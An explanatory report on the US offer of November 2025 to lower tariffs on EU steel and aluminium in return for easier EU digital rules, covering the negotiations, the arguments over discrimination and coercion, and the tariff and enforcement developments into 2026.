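# The US offer to cut EU steel tariffs in return for easier digital rules, November 2025

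## The offer of 24 November 2025 and the dispute behind it

On 24 November 2025 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, offered in Brussels to negotiate over American tariffs on European steel and aluminium if the European Union first found a "balanced approach" to its digital rules. The US had charged a 50% duty on both metals since June, and a wider trade agreement in July had left it in place. US officials named two digital laws in their complaints, the Digital Markets Act (DMA) and the Digital Services Act (DSA), which place the heaviest burden on large online platforms, most of them American. Five days before the offer, the European Commission, the EU's executive, had proposed to amend and partly delay a third law, the AI Act. The timing alone does not show that this proposal was a response to American pressure.

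### The metals tariffs and the 2025 trade deal

President Donald Trump imposed the metals tariffs under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a US president restrict imports on national security grounds. The rate was 25% from 12 March 2025 and 50% from 4 June, according to the chronology in CAP Reform's *Navigating the EU-U.S. trade relationship*. The tariffs also apply to derivative products, which are goods that contain steel or aluminium, such as motorcycles and refrigerators. The US taxes the metal content of these goods at the same rate. In August the US Commerce Department added 407 product codes to the derivative list, so many European manufacturers that had never exported steel itself began paying the steel tariff.

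The 50% rate was an abrupt change for EU steelmakers because it applied to EU steel generally. In 2024, EU mills sent 3.8 million tonnes to the US, and only about 600,000 tonnes of that paid a 25% duty, according to *EU-U.S. statement* (2025), a press release from EUROFER, the European steel producers' association.

Trump meanwhile threatened much broader tariffs, including one of 30% on EU goods from 1 August. On 27 July he and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, met at his golf course in Turnberry, Scotland, and agreed on a US tariff of 15% for most EU goods. The EU promised to abolish its tariffs on American industrial products. The 15% ceiling did not cover steel and aluminium, and the US kept its Section 232 duties on them at 50%, according to the law firm Thompson Hine's note *Details Emerge on the U.S.-EU Trade Deal Announced in July* (2025).

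The two sides set out the deal on 21 August in a nineteen-point Joint Statement. The European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework on an agreement* (2025) is very cautious on metals, stating that the parties "intend to consider the possibility to cooperate" on protecting their markets from overcapacity, the surplus of steel that producers elsewhere sell abroad at low prices, "including through tariff-rate quota solutions". Under a tariff-rate quota, a fixed volume enters at a low duty or none, and only shipments beyond it pay the full rate. European producers wanted such a quota to win back their traditional volumes. But the text contains no tonnage, rate or date, and EUROFER complained on the day of publication that it was vague and set no deadline. The framework is also not legally binding, as the German Marshall Fund, a US think tank, pointed out in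 its guide to the text.

In point 17, which covers digital trade, the US and the EU "commit to address unjustified digital trade barriers", but they do not define "unjustified". The EU promises not to adopt network usage fees, which telecoms operators have wanted to charge large content companies for carrying their traffic. Both sides promise not to put customs duties on electronic transmissions.

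Elsewhere in the statement, the EU promised to work on American concerns about its deforestation regulation, its carbon border levy and its two directives on corporate sustainability, which are all named. The statement does not mention the DMA, the DSA or the AI Act, and artificial intelligence comes up only in an EU plan to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips. The August text also did not make its loosely worded passage on steel depend on its equally loose passage on digital barriers. Lutnick linked the two in November, when he made easier digital rules a condition of lower steel tariffs.

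### The three digital laws

The DMA is a competition law for "gatekeepers", companies whose search engines, app stores, operating systems or social networks are so big that other businesses depend on them to reach customers. For instance, a gatekeeper may not rank its own services above its rivals', and it must let users install apps from competing stores.

The DSA governs how online services handle illegal and harmful content. It covers services of almost every size, but those with more users have more duties. An ordinary platform must give users a way to report illegal material and must explain its decisions to remove posts. A platform with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce the wider risks its service creates, and pay for independent audits.

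The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies to companies that supply or use AI systems in the EU, wherever they are based. It bans a few uses. Its strictest requirements for permitted uses, such as risk management, documentation and human oversight, apply to high-risk AI systems, for example those that sort job applicants or help run critical infrastructure. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can be used for many tasks. Their makers must document them and, for the most capable models, test for and limit serious risks.

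The DMA and the strictest part of the DSA apply to companies largely on the basis of size, which bears on the American complaint because the largest platforms in Europe are mostly American. The AI Act's duties depend mainly on what a system is for or what it can do, so they also apply to a German engineering firm or a French bank.

### The meetings

Lutnick and Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, were making their first visit to Brussels since taking office. They came for a regular meeting of the EU's trade ministers, chaired by Denmark's foreign minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen. According to the Council of the EU's *Foreign Affairs (Trade) Council* (2025), a briefing note of 21 November, the two Americans would join the ministers only for lunch, and no formal decisions were expected.

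The Europeans planned to show that they had kept their side of the July deal and then ask the Americans to carry out more of it. Diplomats gave a similar account beforehand in Agence Europe's *EU countries to try to convince Washington to lower its tariffs*. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, met Greer on the Sunday and Lutnick on the Monday morning, the Slovak agency TASR reported on European Newsroom, a site shared by European news agencies. He told reporters that the EU had bought $200 billion of energy that year under the deal's commitments, and that the American share of its liquefied natural gas imports had risen from 45% to 60%. Asked about a breakthrough on steel, he said that the ministers would take stock that day and would not be negotiating.

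The EU wanted lower tariffs on steel and no tariffs on goods such as wine and spirits, according to a Reuters preview carried as The Financial Express' *EU to push US to honour trade deal by cutting steel tariffs* (2025). A week earlier, Bloomberg's *EU to Warn Lutnick Against Expanding US Steel Tariff Scope* (2025) had reported that EU officials feared the US would keep adding products to the derivative list, against the spirit of the July deal. Šefčovič returned to derivatives after the lunch, arguing that a country that wants to rebuild its industry needs European machines and robots. He also argued that the EU and the US sell each other too little plain steel for either to be a problem for the other.

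Before lunch Lutnick and Greer met Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology. PYMNTS's *US Commerce Secretary Urges EU to Dial Back Digital Rules* (2025) relays a report by the news site Euractiv on the Commission's summary of the meeting. According to that summary, they discussed the "importance" of enforcing the DSA and the DMA, and Virkkunen presented the digital omnibus, the Commission's package of 19 November to simplify EU rules on data, cybersecurity and AI. Lutnick declined to comment on the meeting.

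The lunch with the ministers followed. Reuters reported that it was planned to last 90 minutes; the Czech industry minister, Lukáš Vlček, later described a two-hour debate in a CTK report on European Newsroom. All 27 governments had seats, though not all sent a full minister. A press photograph in BTA's *Belgium EU Trade* (2025) shows Portugal's secretary of state for European affairs at the table. Germany's Katherina Reiche and Latvia's Baiba Braže were among the ministers who attended. In a statement from the Latvian Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025), Braže listed defence, energy and technology among the subjects.

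The Council of the EU's official results, *Foreign Affairs Council (Trade), 24 November 2025* (2025), do not mention digital rules. They describe a "forward looking" discussion of overcapacity, supply chains and economic security, and quote Rasmussen on moving ahead "without undermining the balance of the agreement". Agence Europe's *Washington ties any opening on steel and aluminium trade to EU concessions* is less diplomatic, describing the visit as a reminder of deep divisions. Lutnick and Greer also joined a round table with European business leaders that day, where the director general of the employers' federation asked for lower duties and a predictable environment, according to BusinessEurope's *Business roundtable on EU-U.S. trade and investment relations* (2025).

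### Lutnick's words

Lutnick made the offer at least twice that day, once to reporters in Brussels with Greer and Šefčovič beside him, and once in an interview with Bloomberg Television.

Lutnick suggested to reporters that the EU and its trade ministers "deeply consider trying to analyse their digital rules" and look for a balance. If they found that "balanced approach", which he thought they could, "then we will together with them handle the steel and aluminium issues". These quotes come from a report by the French agency AFP, published by eNCA as *US tells EU to rethink tech rules to secure lower steel duties*. The trade news service Kallanish has nearly the same words in EUROMETAL's *EU-US steel pact hinges on digital rules*. The US Department of Commerce also used the phrase, writing in *U.S. Commerce Secretary Lutnick meets with EU Leaders in Brussels* that he "urged" a balanced approach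 to digital regulation in order to secure an agreement on lower metals tariffs.

Press reports give contradictory versions of one sentence from the briefing. Corlin, in *US to cut steel tariffs only if EU agrees*, a report for Euronews, quotes Lutnick as wanting the EU "to put these rules away, but find the balanced approach". That would mean repealing them, yet Corlin writes in the same article that Lutnick did not call for the rules to go. De La Feld (2025), in *US administration presses EU for big-tech*, reports that he asked for balance and "not to eliminate them", and *EU honouring trade commitments, but US pushing to scrap its digital laws*, in The Brussels Times, quotes him as saying "not to try to abandon them". Both of these versions appear to have been translated into another language and back, so neither can be treated as his exact wording. Euronews most likely dropped a "not".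 The precise phrase remains uncertain without a transcript, but three reporters understood him to be asking for less than abolition.

Lutnick was blunter on television. The phrase most often attached to the interview, "rolling back" the EU's tech rules, is a paraphrase in Bloomberg's *Lutnick Says EU Must Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs* (2025). Lutnick himself said that the US was talking to the Europeans about it and would in exchange come up with "a cool steel and aluminum deal". A longer copy of the same story, *Lutnick says EU must change digital rules for steel tariff deal* (Valero, 2025), quotes him urging the EU to "take the foot off this regulatory framework". PYMNTS quotes a remark that goes further: "That can't be the rules, let's take it off." He seems to have been talking about the user thresholds that bring a company under the DSA and the DMA. Removing those would change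 the laws much more than "balance" suggests, since the thresholds decide which companies carry the heaviest duties.

He also wanted pending cases resolved. According to EUROMETAL, the US expected this and an EU proposal for a framework that it was "comfortable with", after which the two sides could "attack the steel and aluminium" and draw up "a list and a model". EUROMETAL does not identify the cases, but the German agency dpa noted on European Newsroom that the Commission had brought proceedings against Google, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, among others. "Resolved" might have meant a settlement, a lighter penalty or an end to the investigation, which are very different requests to make of an authority that enforces the law.

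The amount of investment Europe was offered varied between reports. Lutnick told reporters of "a trillion dollars of investment", which would add "a point and a half to European GDP". On Bloomberg the figure was "hundreds of billions, possibly one trillion", and PYMNTS reported that sum as annual. None of these reports contains a calculation, a period for the GDP gain or the name of a company that had promised money, so the trillion is best taken as a sales pitch.

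The accounts agree that the US would not move on steel until the EU had changed its digital rules, as Fortnam (2025) reported in *Greer, Lutnick optimistic EU will address digital issues* for the newsletter Inside Trade. They give few details about either half of the bargain. Apart from the remark that seems to concern user thresholds, they quote Lutnick on no specific change to the digital rules. They give no new tariff rate or quota volume, and they leave open whether the EU would have to rewrite its laws or could satisfy the US by enforcing them more gently. The EU therefore could not have accepted the offer as it stood. It would have had to make a proposal and wait to hear whether the Americans were comfortable with it. If they were, the two sides would then have negotiated on steel, much as they had already said in August they intended to consider doing.

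### Which laws the two Americans named

Greer was more specific than Lutnick. According to dpa's account on European Newsroom, he said Washington had long been uneasy about the DMA "and similar legislation", and complained of aggressive enforcement and high fines. EUROMETAL reports that he raised both the DMA and the DSA. In his quoted remarks, Lutnick mentioned only "digital rules" and a "regulatory framework", though the report that PYMNTS relays connects his criticism in the interview to the DSA and the DMA in particular.

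AFP, dpa, Kallanish, Euronews and Eunews covered the briefing, and neither man mentions the AI Act in their reports. Greer's phrase "similar legislation" could include it, but he objected to thresholds that catch almost only American companies and to large fines already imposed, and those features fit the platform laws much better. The AI Act's high-risk duties had not yet begun to apply.

European officials raised AI that day. Virkkunen told the Americans about the proposed pause for high-risk systems, which the Commission had already published. After meeting Lutnick and Greer, Reiche told reporters that Germany wanted AI in its industrial processes and fewer restrictive rules, and that Berlin, too, was critical of EU digital legislation. De La Feld wrote in Eunews that Virkkunen's package "already winks at US multinationals". This was the journalist's own judgement about whom the package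 would please, and De La Feld offers no evidence that anyone in the US government had asked for it.

In July the Centre for European Reform (2025), a think tank, listed a weaker AI Act among Trump's apparent demands on technology, along with a weaker DSA and an end to the DMA and digital services taxes. The US was therefore interested in having the AI Act loosened before November, although the reports of the Brussels briefing do not show Lutnick or Greer making this a condition for cutting steel tariffs.

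## The American case and the European answers

Greer made the fuller argument against the EU's digital laws on 24 November, in remarks to reporters that Euronews' *Europe Today* (2025) broadcast the next morning. He complained that with the laws' thresholds "it's nearly only US companies that are captured", and that under aggressive enforcement those companies sometimes feel "like the goalposts are moved". He also objected to the size of the fines and to European rules affecting American firms' global revenues.

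The remark about global revenues probably refers to how the Commission calculates fines. It can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the DMA, and up to 20% for repeat offences, according to the German Marshall Fund's *The EU’s Digital Markets Act and Digital Services Act*. A company that earns most of its money outside Europe could therefore be fined much more than a tenth of its European sales. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has argued that such fines work like tariffs, according to *It’s Time for U.S. Competition Regulators to Learn*, an article in the Georgetown Law Technology Review.

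Lutnick's complaint was more commercial. PYMNTS reported that he wanted a model that would let large platforms "grow and build". He told Bloomberg Television that Europe should make its rules "more inviting to our big companies", according to *US presses Europe on rules for big tech companies*, a BBC story carried by Capital FM. He seemed to want something better than the equal treatment Greer was asking for.

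The strongest version of the discrimination argument is in *Comments to the European Commission for Its First Review* (2025), a submission by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. ITIF argues that a company with modest revenue can still have a lot of power in a digital market, so a law about market power should reach some smaller firms. But the DMA has a high revenue threshold. ITIF says the drafters set it high because they wanted to catch five American companies: Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. It cites Andreas Schwab, the German member who led the European Parliament's work on the law, as having made this clear.

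If the rules do burden mainly foreign suppliers, they can restrict imports of services much as a tariff restricts imports of goods, which is why the US thinks they belong in trade talks. Trump took this view in *Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion* (White House, 2025), a February memorandum to his trade and finance officials. According to the industry association NetChoice, Greer's office then listed both the DMA and the AI Act in its 2025 report on foreign trade barriers, published months before the Brussels meeting.

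Greer later argued that the EU had already made a promise on the subject. Bloomberg Law's *Greer ‘Disappointed’ in EU Treatment of US Tech After Trade Deal* (2025) quotes him as saying on 10 December that the July agreement had "language about no discrimination against US digital actors". The closest passage in the Joint Statement concerns "unjustified" digital barriers. A discriminatory law would presumably be unjustified, but the EU denies that its laws discriminate, so this argument holds only if the first one does.

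### The answers from Brussels

Virkkunen had defended the two platform laws long before the visit. In February she told Politico that the rules were "very fair" and the same for American, European and Chinese companies, as Fortune (2025) reported. After new threats from Trump in the summer, she wrote on X on 1 September that the laws were sovereign and non-discriminatory. She added that she would "keep enforcing them, for our kids, citizens and businesses", according to Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen defends application of European digital legislation*. On 24 November she again stressed the importance of both laws, which Corlin took as a sign that the Commission would not weaken them for the time being.

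Šefčovič told reporters the same day that the rules were "not discriminatory" and not aimed at American companies, but he was vague about whether the EU would negotiate over them. The BBC understood him to say that the EU still held that they were not negotiable. According to the AFP report on eNCA, he refused to comment when pressed on whether they were a red line, and he spoke of finding ways to "launch this process on the digital matters". A Commission spokesperson later insisted on the EU's "sovereign right to legislate". *US-EU Trade Talks Link Steel Tariffs to EU Tech Rules* (Duran, 2025) reports that another spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that the EU would not compromise on digital or tax rules in trade talks.

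The firmest answer came that evening from Teresa Ribera, the Commission vice-president in charge of competition. She said that the European digital rulebook was "not up for negotiation", that Europeans had adopted their rules to keep markets fair and protect consumers, and that it was "our duty to preserve our values" (Van Campenhout and Foo, 2025, *European digital rule-book not up for negotiation, says EU’s Ribera*, Reuters). In an interview that Politico published on 27 November, she called Lutnick's offer "blackmail".

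Ribera had already taken this line in August, when she called the EU's right to make its own digital rules "quite an obvious thing that we will defend", in The Irish Times' *Stand up to Trump on Big Tech, says EU antitrust chief* (2025). The same article reports, citing people involved, that the US had pressed for changes to digital regulation during the trade talks. Lutnick's demand was therefore not new to the Commission in November, though he had now publicly tied it to steel.

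Šefčovič sounded firmer by 15 December. He told Bloomberg Television that the EU had adopted its regulations democratically and would "protect our tech sovereignty" (Bloomberg Law, *EU Pushes Back Against US Effort to Change Bloc’s Tech Rules*, 2025). In April 2026 he said that the EU could give nothing "that concerns our legislation" but was ready for a "digital dialogue" (Corlin and Tadeo, *We are ready to discuss digital rules with the US*, 2026).

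The commissioners' jobs probably explain much of their difference in tone. The departments under Ribera and Virkkunen enforce the DMA together, and their decisions would look political if either commissioner treated a case as something to trade. Šefčovič had to get the metals tariffs down, so he needed the Americans to keep talking to him.

### Disagreement within Europe

Reiche, economy minister of Germany, the EU's largest economy, broke with the Commission's line on the day of the offer. She called for fewer restrictive rules, citing the DSA and the DMA, the two laws the Americans were complaining about, dpa reported on European Newsroom. She also wanted relief on metals, saying that German manufacturers had built machines they could not ship to the US and that their sales were falling sharply. She agreed with the Americans that the two laws were too restrictive, but her argument for lighter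 rules was about German industry's use of AI, and dpa does not quote her as accepting Lutnick's exchange.

French politicians mostly leaned toward the opposite view. Stéphane Séjourné, the French vice-president of the Commission, spoke out in August against Trump's threats over technology rules, as did Ribera, according to the European Policy Centre's commentary *Chorus of Dismay Grows Over EU–US Trade Deal*. In February 2026, during a later tariff dispute, France's trade minister, Nicolas Forissier, said the EU had "the appropriate instruments" to respond if it needed to. Arab News reported this in *France says EU has the tools to hit back at Trump*, citing the Financial Times.

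Some members of the European Parliament had been angry since the summer. Marie-Pierre Vedrenne, a French liberal, wrote before Lutnick's visit that the EU "can no longer submit" to people who use tariffs for blackmail, Courthouse News reported. Two days after the visit, the Parliament adopted a report on protecting children online that called for full enforcement of the DSA. Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, another French liberal, who helped draft the report, said that Europe's digital laws were "not for sale". Roic AI's *Lutnick links US tariff relief to EU digital rule concessions* (2025), from an investors' news service, presents the vote as a direct reply to Lutnick. The text itself is unlikely to have been a reply, since parliamentary reports take months to prepare, but Yon-Courtin's remark may well have been.

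Margrethe Vestager, competition commissioner when the EU adopted the DMA and the DSA, also urged the Commission to hold firm. She told Euronews on 25 November that steel and technology were "two completely different discussions" and that the platform laws were "not against anyone". In the same interview she praised the digital omnibus for its "pragmatic, sensible simplifications", including changes to when and how the AI Act would apply. Opponents of the American demand on the platform laws could therefore still want a lighter AI Act for unrelated reasons.

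Armangau (2025) reported in the Euronews article *EU must ‘stand by the promises made’ on digital rules* that the Commission was "desperately seeking" a lower metals tariff because companies were pushing for one. A European official told Euronews that steel and digital rules were separate files and that the two sides should treat them that way. This position suited the Commission but gave steel and machinery companies no idea when their tariffs would fall.

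### Do the laws discriminate against American companies?

The DMA's criteria for gatekeepers do not mention nationality. According to ITIF's *The EU's Single-Firm Conduct Regulation* (2025), a company must operate in at least three EU countries and serve more than 45 million monthly users and at least 10,000 business users. It must also have either an annual turnover of at least €7.5 billion or a market value above €75 billion.

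In November 2025 seven companies had this status: the five that ITIF names, plus Booking and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. *State of Play on Key Digital Trade Barriers* (2025), from CCIA, a lobby group for American technology companies, counts six of the seven companies and 23 of the 24 services covered by the DMA as American. ITIF counts two services from non-American companies. The two groups most likely disagree about Booking.com, which is based in Amsterdam but owned by the American company Booking Holdings. On either count, Greer was right that the law applies almost only to US firms.

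The Commission has some discretion beyond the numerical thresholds, and it has not always used it against American companies. When it designated Booking, it also exempted other services belonging to Apple, Microsoft, X and ByteDance, according to LexBlog's *When the rubber hits the digital road* (2025).

ITIF sees further proof of bias in enforcement, since every DMA investigation and fine announced by September 2025 was against an American gatekeeper. But the thresholds capture mostly American services, so a run of American cases is likely even without bias in enforcement. On CCIA's count, five services picked at random from the 24 would all be American 79% of the time. The argument therefore still depends on whether the thresholds are fair.

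The cases open or recently decided that autumn also fell under different laws, which the American complaint tended to run together:

- Google's fine of €2.95 billion, from September, was for breaking the EU's ordinary antitrust rules. These are much older than the DMA and have no user thresholds. The law firm Steptoe puts the DMA fines of 2025 at €3.65 billion, but that total is only right if it includes the Google fine.
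- The fines that the Commission had actually imposed under the DMA were €500 million for Apple and €200 million for Meta. Both came out of investigations that it opened in 2024, into Apple's app store and Meta's policy of making users pay or consent to personalised advertising. A parallel DMA case, on whether Google favours its own services in search results, had not led to a fine.
- The Amazon and Microsoft cases were new. The Commission opened market investigations into cloud computing on 18 November, six days before the lunch, according to Mayer Brown's *Europe Daily News* (2025). Their purpose was to decide whether the DMA should cover the two companies' cloud services. The Commission had not accused either company of breaking the law.

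The DMA fines were also small for companies of this size, at well under 1% of annual revenue in each case. Corlin (2026) reported in *EU Competition chief defends 'discreet' handling of big tech cases* that the Commission denied holding back because of American pressure and said that the infringements had been short and the law was new. Greer's point about global turnover correctly describes the maximum fine, but the Commission's fines were far below it.

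The US Chamber of Commerce's *Arbitrary and Abusive US Chamber Report on EU Fines of American Companies* argues that fines on American companies have been "orders of magnitude larger" than those on European ones. Part of the report compares American companies' fines for abusing a dominant position with European companies' fines for joining cartels. These are different offences, and fines also tend to rise with a company's turnover, so the gap is weak evidence of bias.

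Under the DSA the Commission has pursued more companies from outside the United States. CFG's *Enforcement spotlight* (2025) reports that in May 2025 it opened proceedings against four pornography sites, Pornhub, Stripchat, XNXX and XVideos, for failing to keep minors out. None of the four is American. The Commission also issued preliminary findings against TikTok that month over its advertising records, and later announced that TikTok had given binding commitments to settle the matter. American authorities have objected to some of the same behaviour as the Europeans. The US Justice Department, for example, has its own competition case against Apple.

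All this makes deliberate discrimination by nationality hard to prove, though it does not make the American grievance baseless. Schwab's reported aim is the best evidence of intent, but he was one negotiator among many, and the finished law also applied to a Chinese company. The main disagreement is over whether size is a fair test. The Commission considers size central, and its *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) describes an internet in which a "small group of digital gatekeepers" control large ecosystems. ITIF thinks revenue is a poor measure of that control. The American case would be much stronger if its supporters could identify a European platform with similar power over other businesses that escapes the DMA only because it earns too little.

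### Bargaining or coercion?

Governments routinely ask each other to change domestic rules in trade talks. The US has put clauses against digital regulation into trade agreements with countries such as Malaysia, Indonesia and Cambodia, according to *The New Containment Doctrine*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. The EU had also promised in August to talk about digital barriers, and it was now asking for lower metals tariffs, which the July deal had not given it. From the American side, Lutnick was only stating what the US wanted in return.

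The US was offering to cut a metals tariff that it had imposed itself and had doubled to 50% less than six months earlier. Lutnick spoke to Bloomberg of "the carrot and the stick".

The EU defines economic coercion in its anti-coercion instrument, Regulation (EU) 2023/2675. It adopted the instrument in November 2023, partly because of Trump's first term, when he threatened France with tariffs over a planned tax on digital companies. Three weeks after the visit, Joachim Schild, a political scientist at the University of Trier, applied the definition to Lutnick's offer in *US Coercion and EU Responses* (2025). The paper quotes Article 2(1), which sets four conditions for coercion. A non-EU country must apply or threaten a measure that affects trade or investment. It must do so to prevent or obtain a decision, such as the adoption, change or repeal of a law. That decision must be "a particular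 act" of the EU or a member state. The pressure must also interfere in the "legitimate sovereign choices" of the EU or that state.

Schild concludes that the American threats fit the definition. The first part is easily met, because the US was already applying a 50% tariff and Lutnick spoke as a member of its government.

The purpose of the tariffs is harder to establish. Trump had imposed the metals tariffs under a national security law, and the US could argue that it was keeping them for national security and owed nobody a reduction. Lutnick weakened this defence when he said that the US would "handle" the tariffs once the EU had rebalanced its digital rules. If a change in platform law was enough to bring the tariffs down, then by November the US was keeping them at least partly to get that change. American law also has a separate procedure for complaints about unfair foreign regulation,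 Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, under which the US Trade Representative investigates before retaliating. ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026) was still arguing for its use against the DMA the following June.

Lutnick was vague about what he wanted changed, so the US could also have denied that it was after "a particular act". But Greer named the DMA, and Lutnick wanted outstanding cases resolved, which would require specific decisions by the Commission. The last part, interference in sovereign choices, depends on whether the laws are legitimate. A government that thinks they discriminate would say they are not. The EU answered that it was regulating its own market by democratic means, and on the evidence above that is the better argument.

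The offer took the form of a bargain but was probably coercion under the EU's own law, though lawyers would dispute its purpose. That law does not require the EU to act. The Commission would first have had to examine the case, and the member states would then have had to agree by qualified majority that coercion existed. The EU could then have used countermeasures, which include tariffs, limits on services and investment, and the exclusion of American companies from public contracts. Building that majority would have been awkward while Germany's economy minister was criticising the same laws as Lutnick.

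Schild himself attributes the EU's restraint to US power. He argues that the US could do more damage at every stage of an escalating dispute because it could bring in Europe's security and military support for Ukraine. He cites Sabine Weyand, the Commission's most senior trade official, who said of the July talks that "these were not negotiations" and that the EU had been under massive pressure to settle quickly. He suggests cheaper responses, such as compensating the industries hit by the tariffs and, in the longer term, spending more on defence so that Europe depends less on the US.

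*Thrown under the omnibus*, a commentary from the European Council on Foreign Relations, agrees with Ribera that the offer was blackmail but argues that the EU invites more demands each time it declines to use the tools it has. Schild accepts that giving in would reward the US but worries that retaliation would cost Europe more. The Parliament was also split. When Trump made new threats in January 2026, the centre-right European People's Party, its largest group, was reluctant to use the anti-coercion instrument, according to Agence Europe's *In European Parliament, EPP shows little inclination to mobilise ‘anti-coercion’ tool*. Steptoe still described the instrument as untested that spring.

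## Steel tariffs and digital enforcement after the offer

The exchange Lutnick proposed had not taken place by early December 2026. The US was still charging up to 50% on European steel and aluminium, and since his visit the Commission had fined American companies under both the DSA and the DMA. The EU came closest to a concession in the spring, when it agreed to hold talks with Washington about digital rules, but the US did not cut the metals tariffs in return.

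### The metals tariffs in 2026

EU steel exports to the US were 30% lower in the second half of 2025 than a year earlier, according to EUROFER figures in Free Malaysia Today's *EU steel exports to US plummet 30% after Trump tariffs*. EU mills shipped 3.8 million tonnes to the US in 2024. If those shipments were spread evenly over the year, the drop was a little under 600,000 tonnes. EUROFER blamed the tariffs. Most EU steel entered the US free of the 25% duty in 2024, so the fall reflects the end of that relief as well as the later doubling of the rate. But total EU goods exports to the US grew from €536 billion to €555 billion in 2025, according to the European Commission's *The EU-US trade deal*.

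On 20 February 2026, the day EUROFER released its figures, the US Supreme Court struck down Trump's global tariffs, including the 15% rate on most EU goods. Trump had imposed them under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which gives presidents special powers in a national emergency, and the Court ruled that he had exceeded those powers. The metals tariffs stayed in force because they rest on a different law, Section 232. This was awkward for the EU, which had already accepted the 15% rate and most wanted to reduce the metals tariffs.

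Trump filled the gap with a temporary 10% tariff on imports from all countries while his officials prepared more durable tariffs under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. USTR's *Section 301 Investigations* lists one case opened on 11 March into surplus manufacturing capacity and another opened on 12 March into goods made with forced labour. The capacity case covered sixteen economies, including the EU, according to Thompson Hine's *USTR Initiates Section 301 Investigations* (2026). The forced labour case produced the first new tariffs. On 23 July the White House announced double-digit rates for more than 60 countries, including the EU, to replace the temporary 10% tariff.

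None of this lowered the duty on steel. Šefčovič spent several days in Washington in April, with steel and aluminium at the top of the agenda. He again proposed a "steel ring", apparently a joint defence against cheap surplus steel from elsewhere. Corlin and Tadeo reported that he put the world's excess capacity at 720 million tonnes, about five times what Europe consumes. He also pointed out that the EU was halving its own steel imports with new tariffs and quotas, so the two sides shared a problem and could work on it together. During the visit the Americans agreed to cooperate on critical minerals but made no concessions on steel, and Šefčovič said afterwards that there was still a problem.

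Derivative products were no better off by the summer. On its trade deal page, last updated on 27 July, the Commission says the US tariffs on them are "as high as 50%". This suggests that some derivatives faced lower tariffs, but the Commission does not list the rates.

### The EU's deadline for derivative products

The EU gave itself some leverage in June 2026, when it adopted two regulations to carry out its side of the 2025 trade deal. The European Parliament's trade committee had twice postponed its vote on them, first in January after Trump threatened European countries over Greenland, and again in February after the Supreme Court ruling. Members of the Parliament also added conditions to the Commission's draft.

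The main regulation removes the EU's remaining tariffs on American industrial goods and lowers those on some seafood and farm products, according to EUbusiness' *EU gives final approval to EU-US trade tariffs deal* (2026). The Commission can suspend these tariff cuts if the US still charges more than 15% on EU steel and aluminium derivatives on 31 December 2026. The regulation also requires it to report by 1 December on the treatment of derivatives. The European Parliament's *Agreement reached to put EU-US trade on a more stable footing* traces the condition to August 2025, when the US expanded its derivative list.

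The clause could help a German machine builder or an Italian motorcycle maker. It does much less for a steel mill, because it does not cover plain steel and aluminium. The US could meet the condition by charging 15% on a European refrigerator while still charging 50% on the sheet steel used to make one. The mill would then gain only if European manufacturers sold more in America and bought more steel at home. The condition is also unrelated to digital rules, so the US could meet it without getting anything on the DMA, or ignore it because meeting it would bring no change to the DMA.

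Suspension would not be automatic either. The Commission says on its page that the US "must" bring its derivative tariffs down to 15% or "face suspension of EU concessions", but the Parliament's weaker wording is that the Commission "will be able to" suspend them. The Commission could therefore let the date pass and keep talking. The US could also fairly reply that the 2025 deal left the metals tariffs outside the 15% ceiling and that the EU wrote this condition into its own law afterwards.

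The regulation contains two broader grounds for suspension. The Commission may act if the US breaks its commitments, undermines the aims of the deal or disrupts balanced trade, for example with discriminatory measures. It may also act if the US fails to address EU concerns about goods that had the 15% ceiling until 24 February 2026, when the Supreme Court ruling began to affect them. An EU lawyer could argue that the 50% duty on plain steel meets the first ground, but the deal left that duty in place, so it would be hard to call it a breach. Any suspension would restore EU tariffs on American goods. The preferences do not cover digital services, so suspending them would barely affect the companies with most to gain from a weaker DMA. The main regulation expires at the end of 2029.

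### From the fine on X to the talks of April

The Commission fined X, Elon Musk's social network, €120 million in December 2025 for breaking the DSA's transparency rules, according to AlgeriaTech. The decision came within weeks of Lutnick's visit.

On 16 December Greer's office extended the US reply beyond steel, threatening in a social media post to impose fees or restrictions on European service companies. Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* lists some of the firms it named, including DHL, the software maker SAP, the advertising group Publicis and Mistral AI, a French developer of AI models. The office contrasted European companies' free access to the American market with Europe's treatment of US companies, which it said supported millions of jobs in Europe (Fortune, 2025). An unnamed person told Accounting Today that the US was preparing a Section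 301 investigation. As of May 2026, the official list of Section 301 cases did not include one on EU digital rules.

By April the two sides were talking instead. ITIF quotes Greer describing discussions with the Commission "really for the first time ever, on DMA". The US had little interest in reviving the Trade and Technology Council, the formal body that the Biden administration had used for such disputes, for the "digital dialogue" that Šefčovič wanted. It preferred to discuss particular issues directly. Corlin and Tadeo also noticed that officials in Brussels had begun to talk more about cooperation and less about fines.

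This was probably the best moment for some version of Lutnick's bargain. The Commission could have presented lighter enforcement as a result of better compliance, and the US could have presented a steel quota as a joint response to Chinese overcapacity. But Washington still treated easier digital rules as a condition for lower metals tariffs, and talks alone did not meet that condition.

### The Google fine of July 2026

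The calmer period ended in July. Trump had already threatened a 100% tariff on imports from EU countries that planned new digital services taxes, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*. Digital services taxes are national taxes on technology companies' revenues, separate from the DMA and the DSA.

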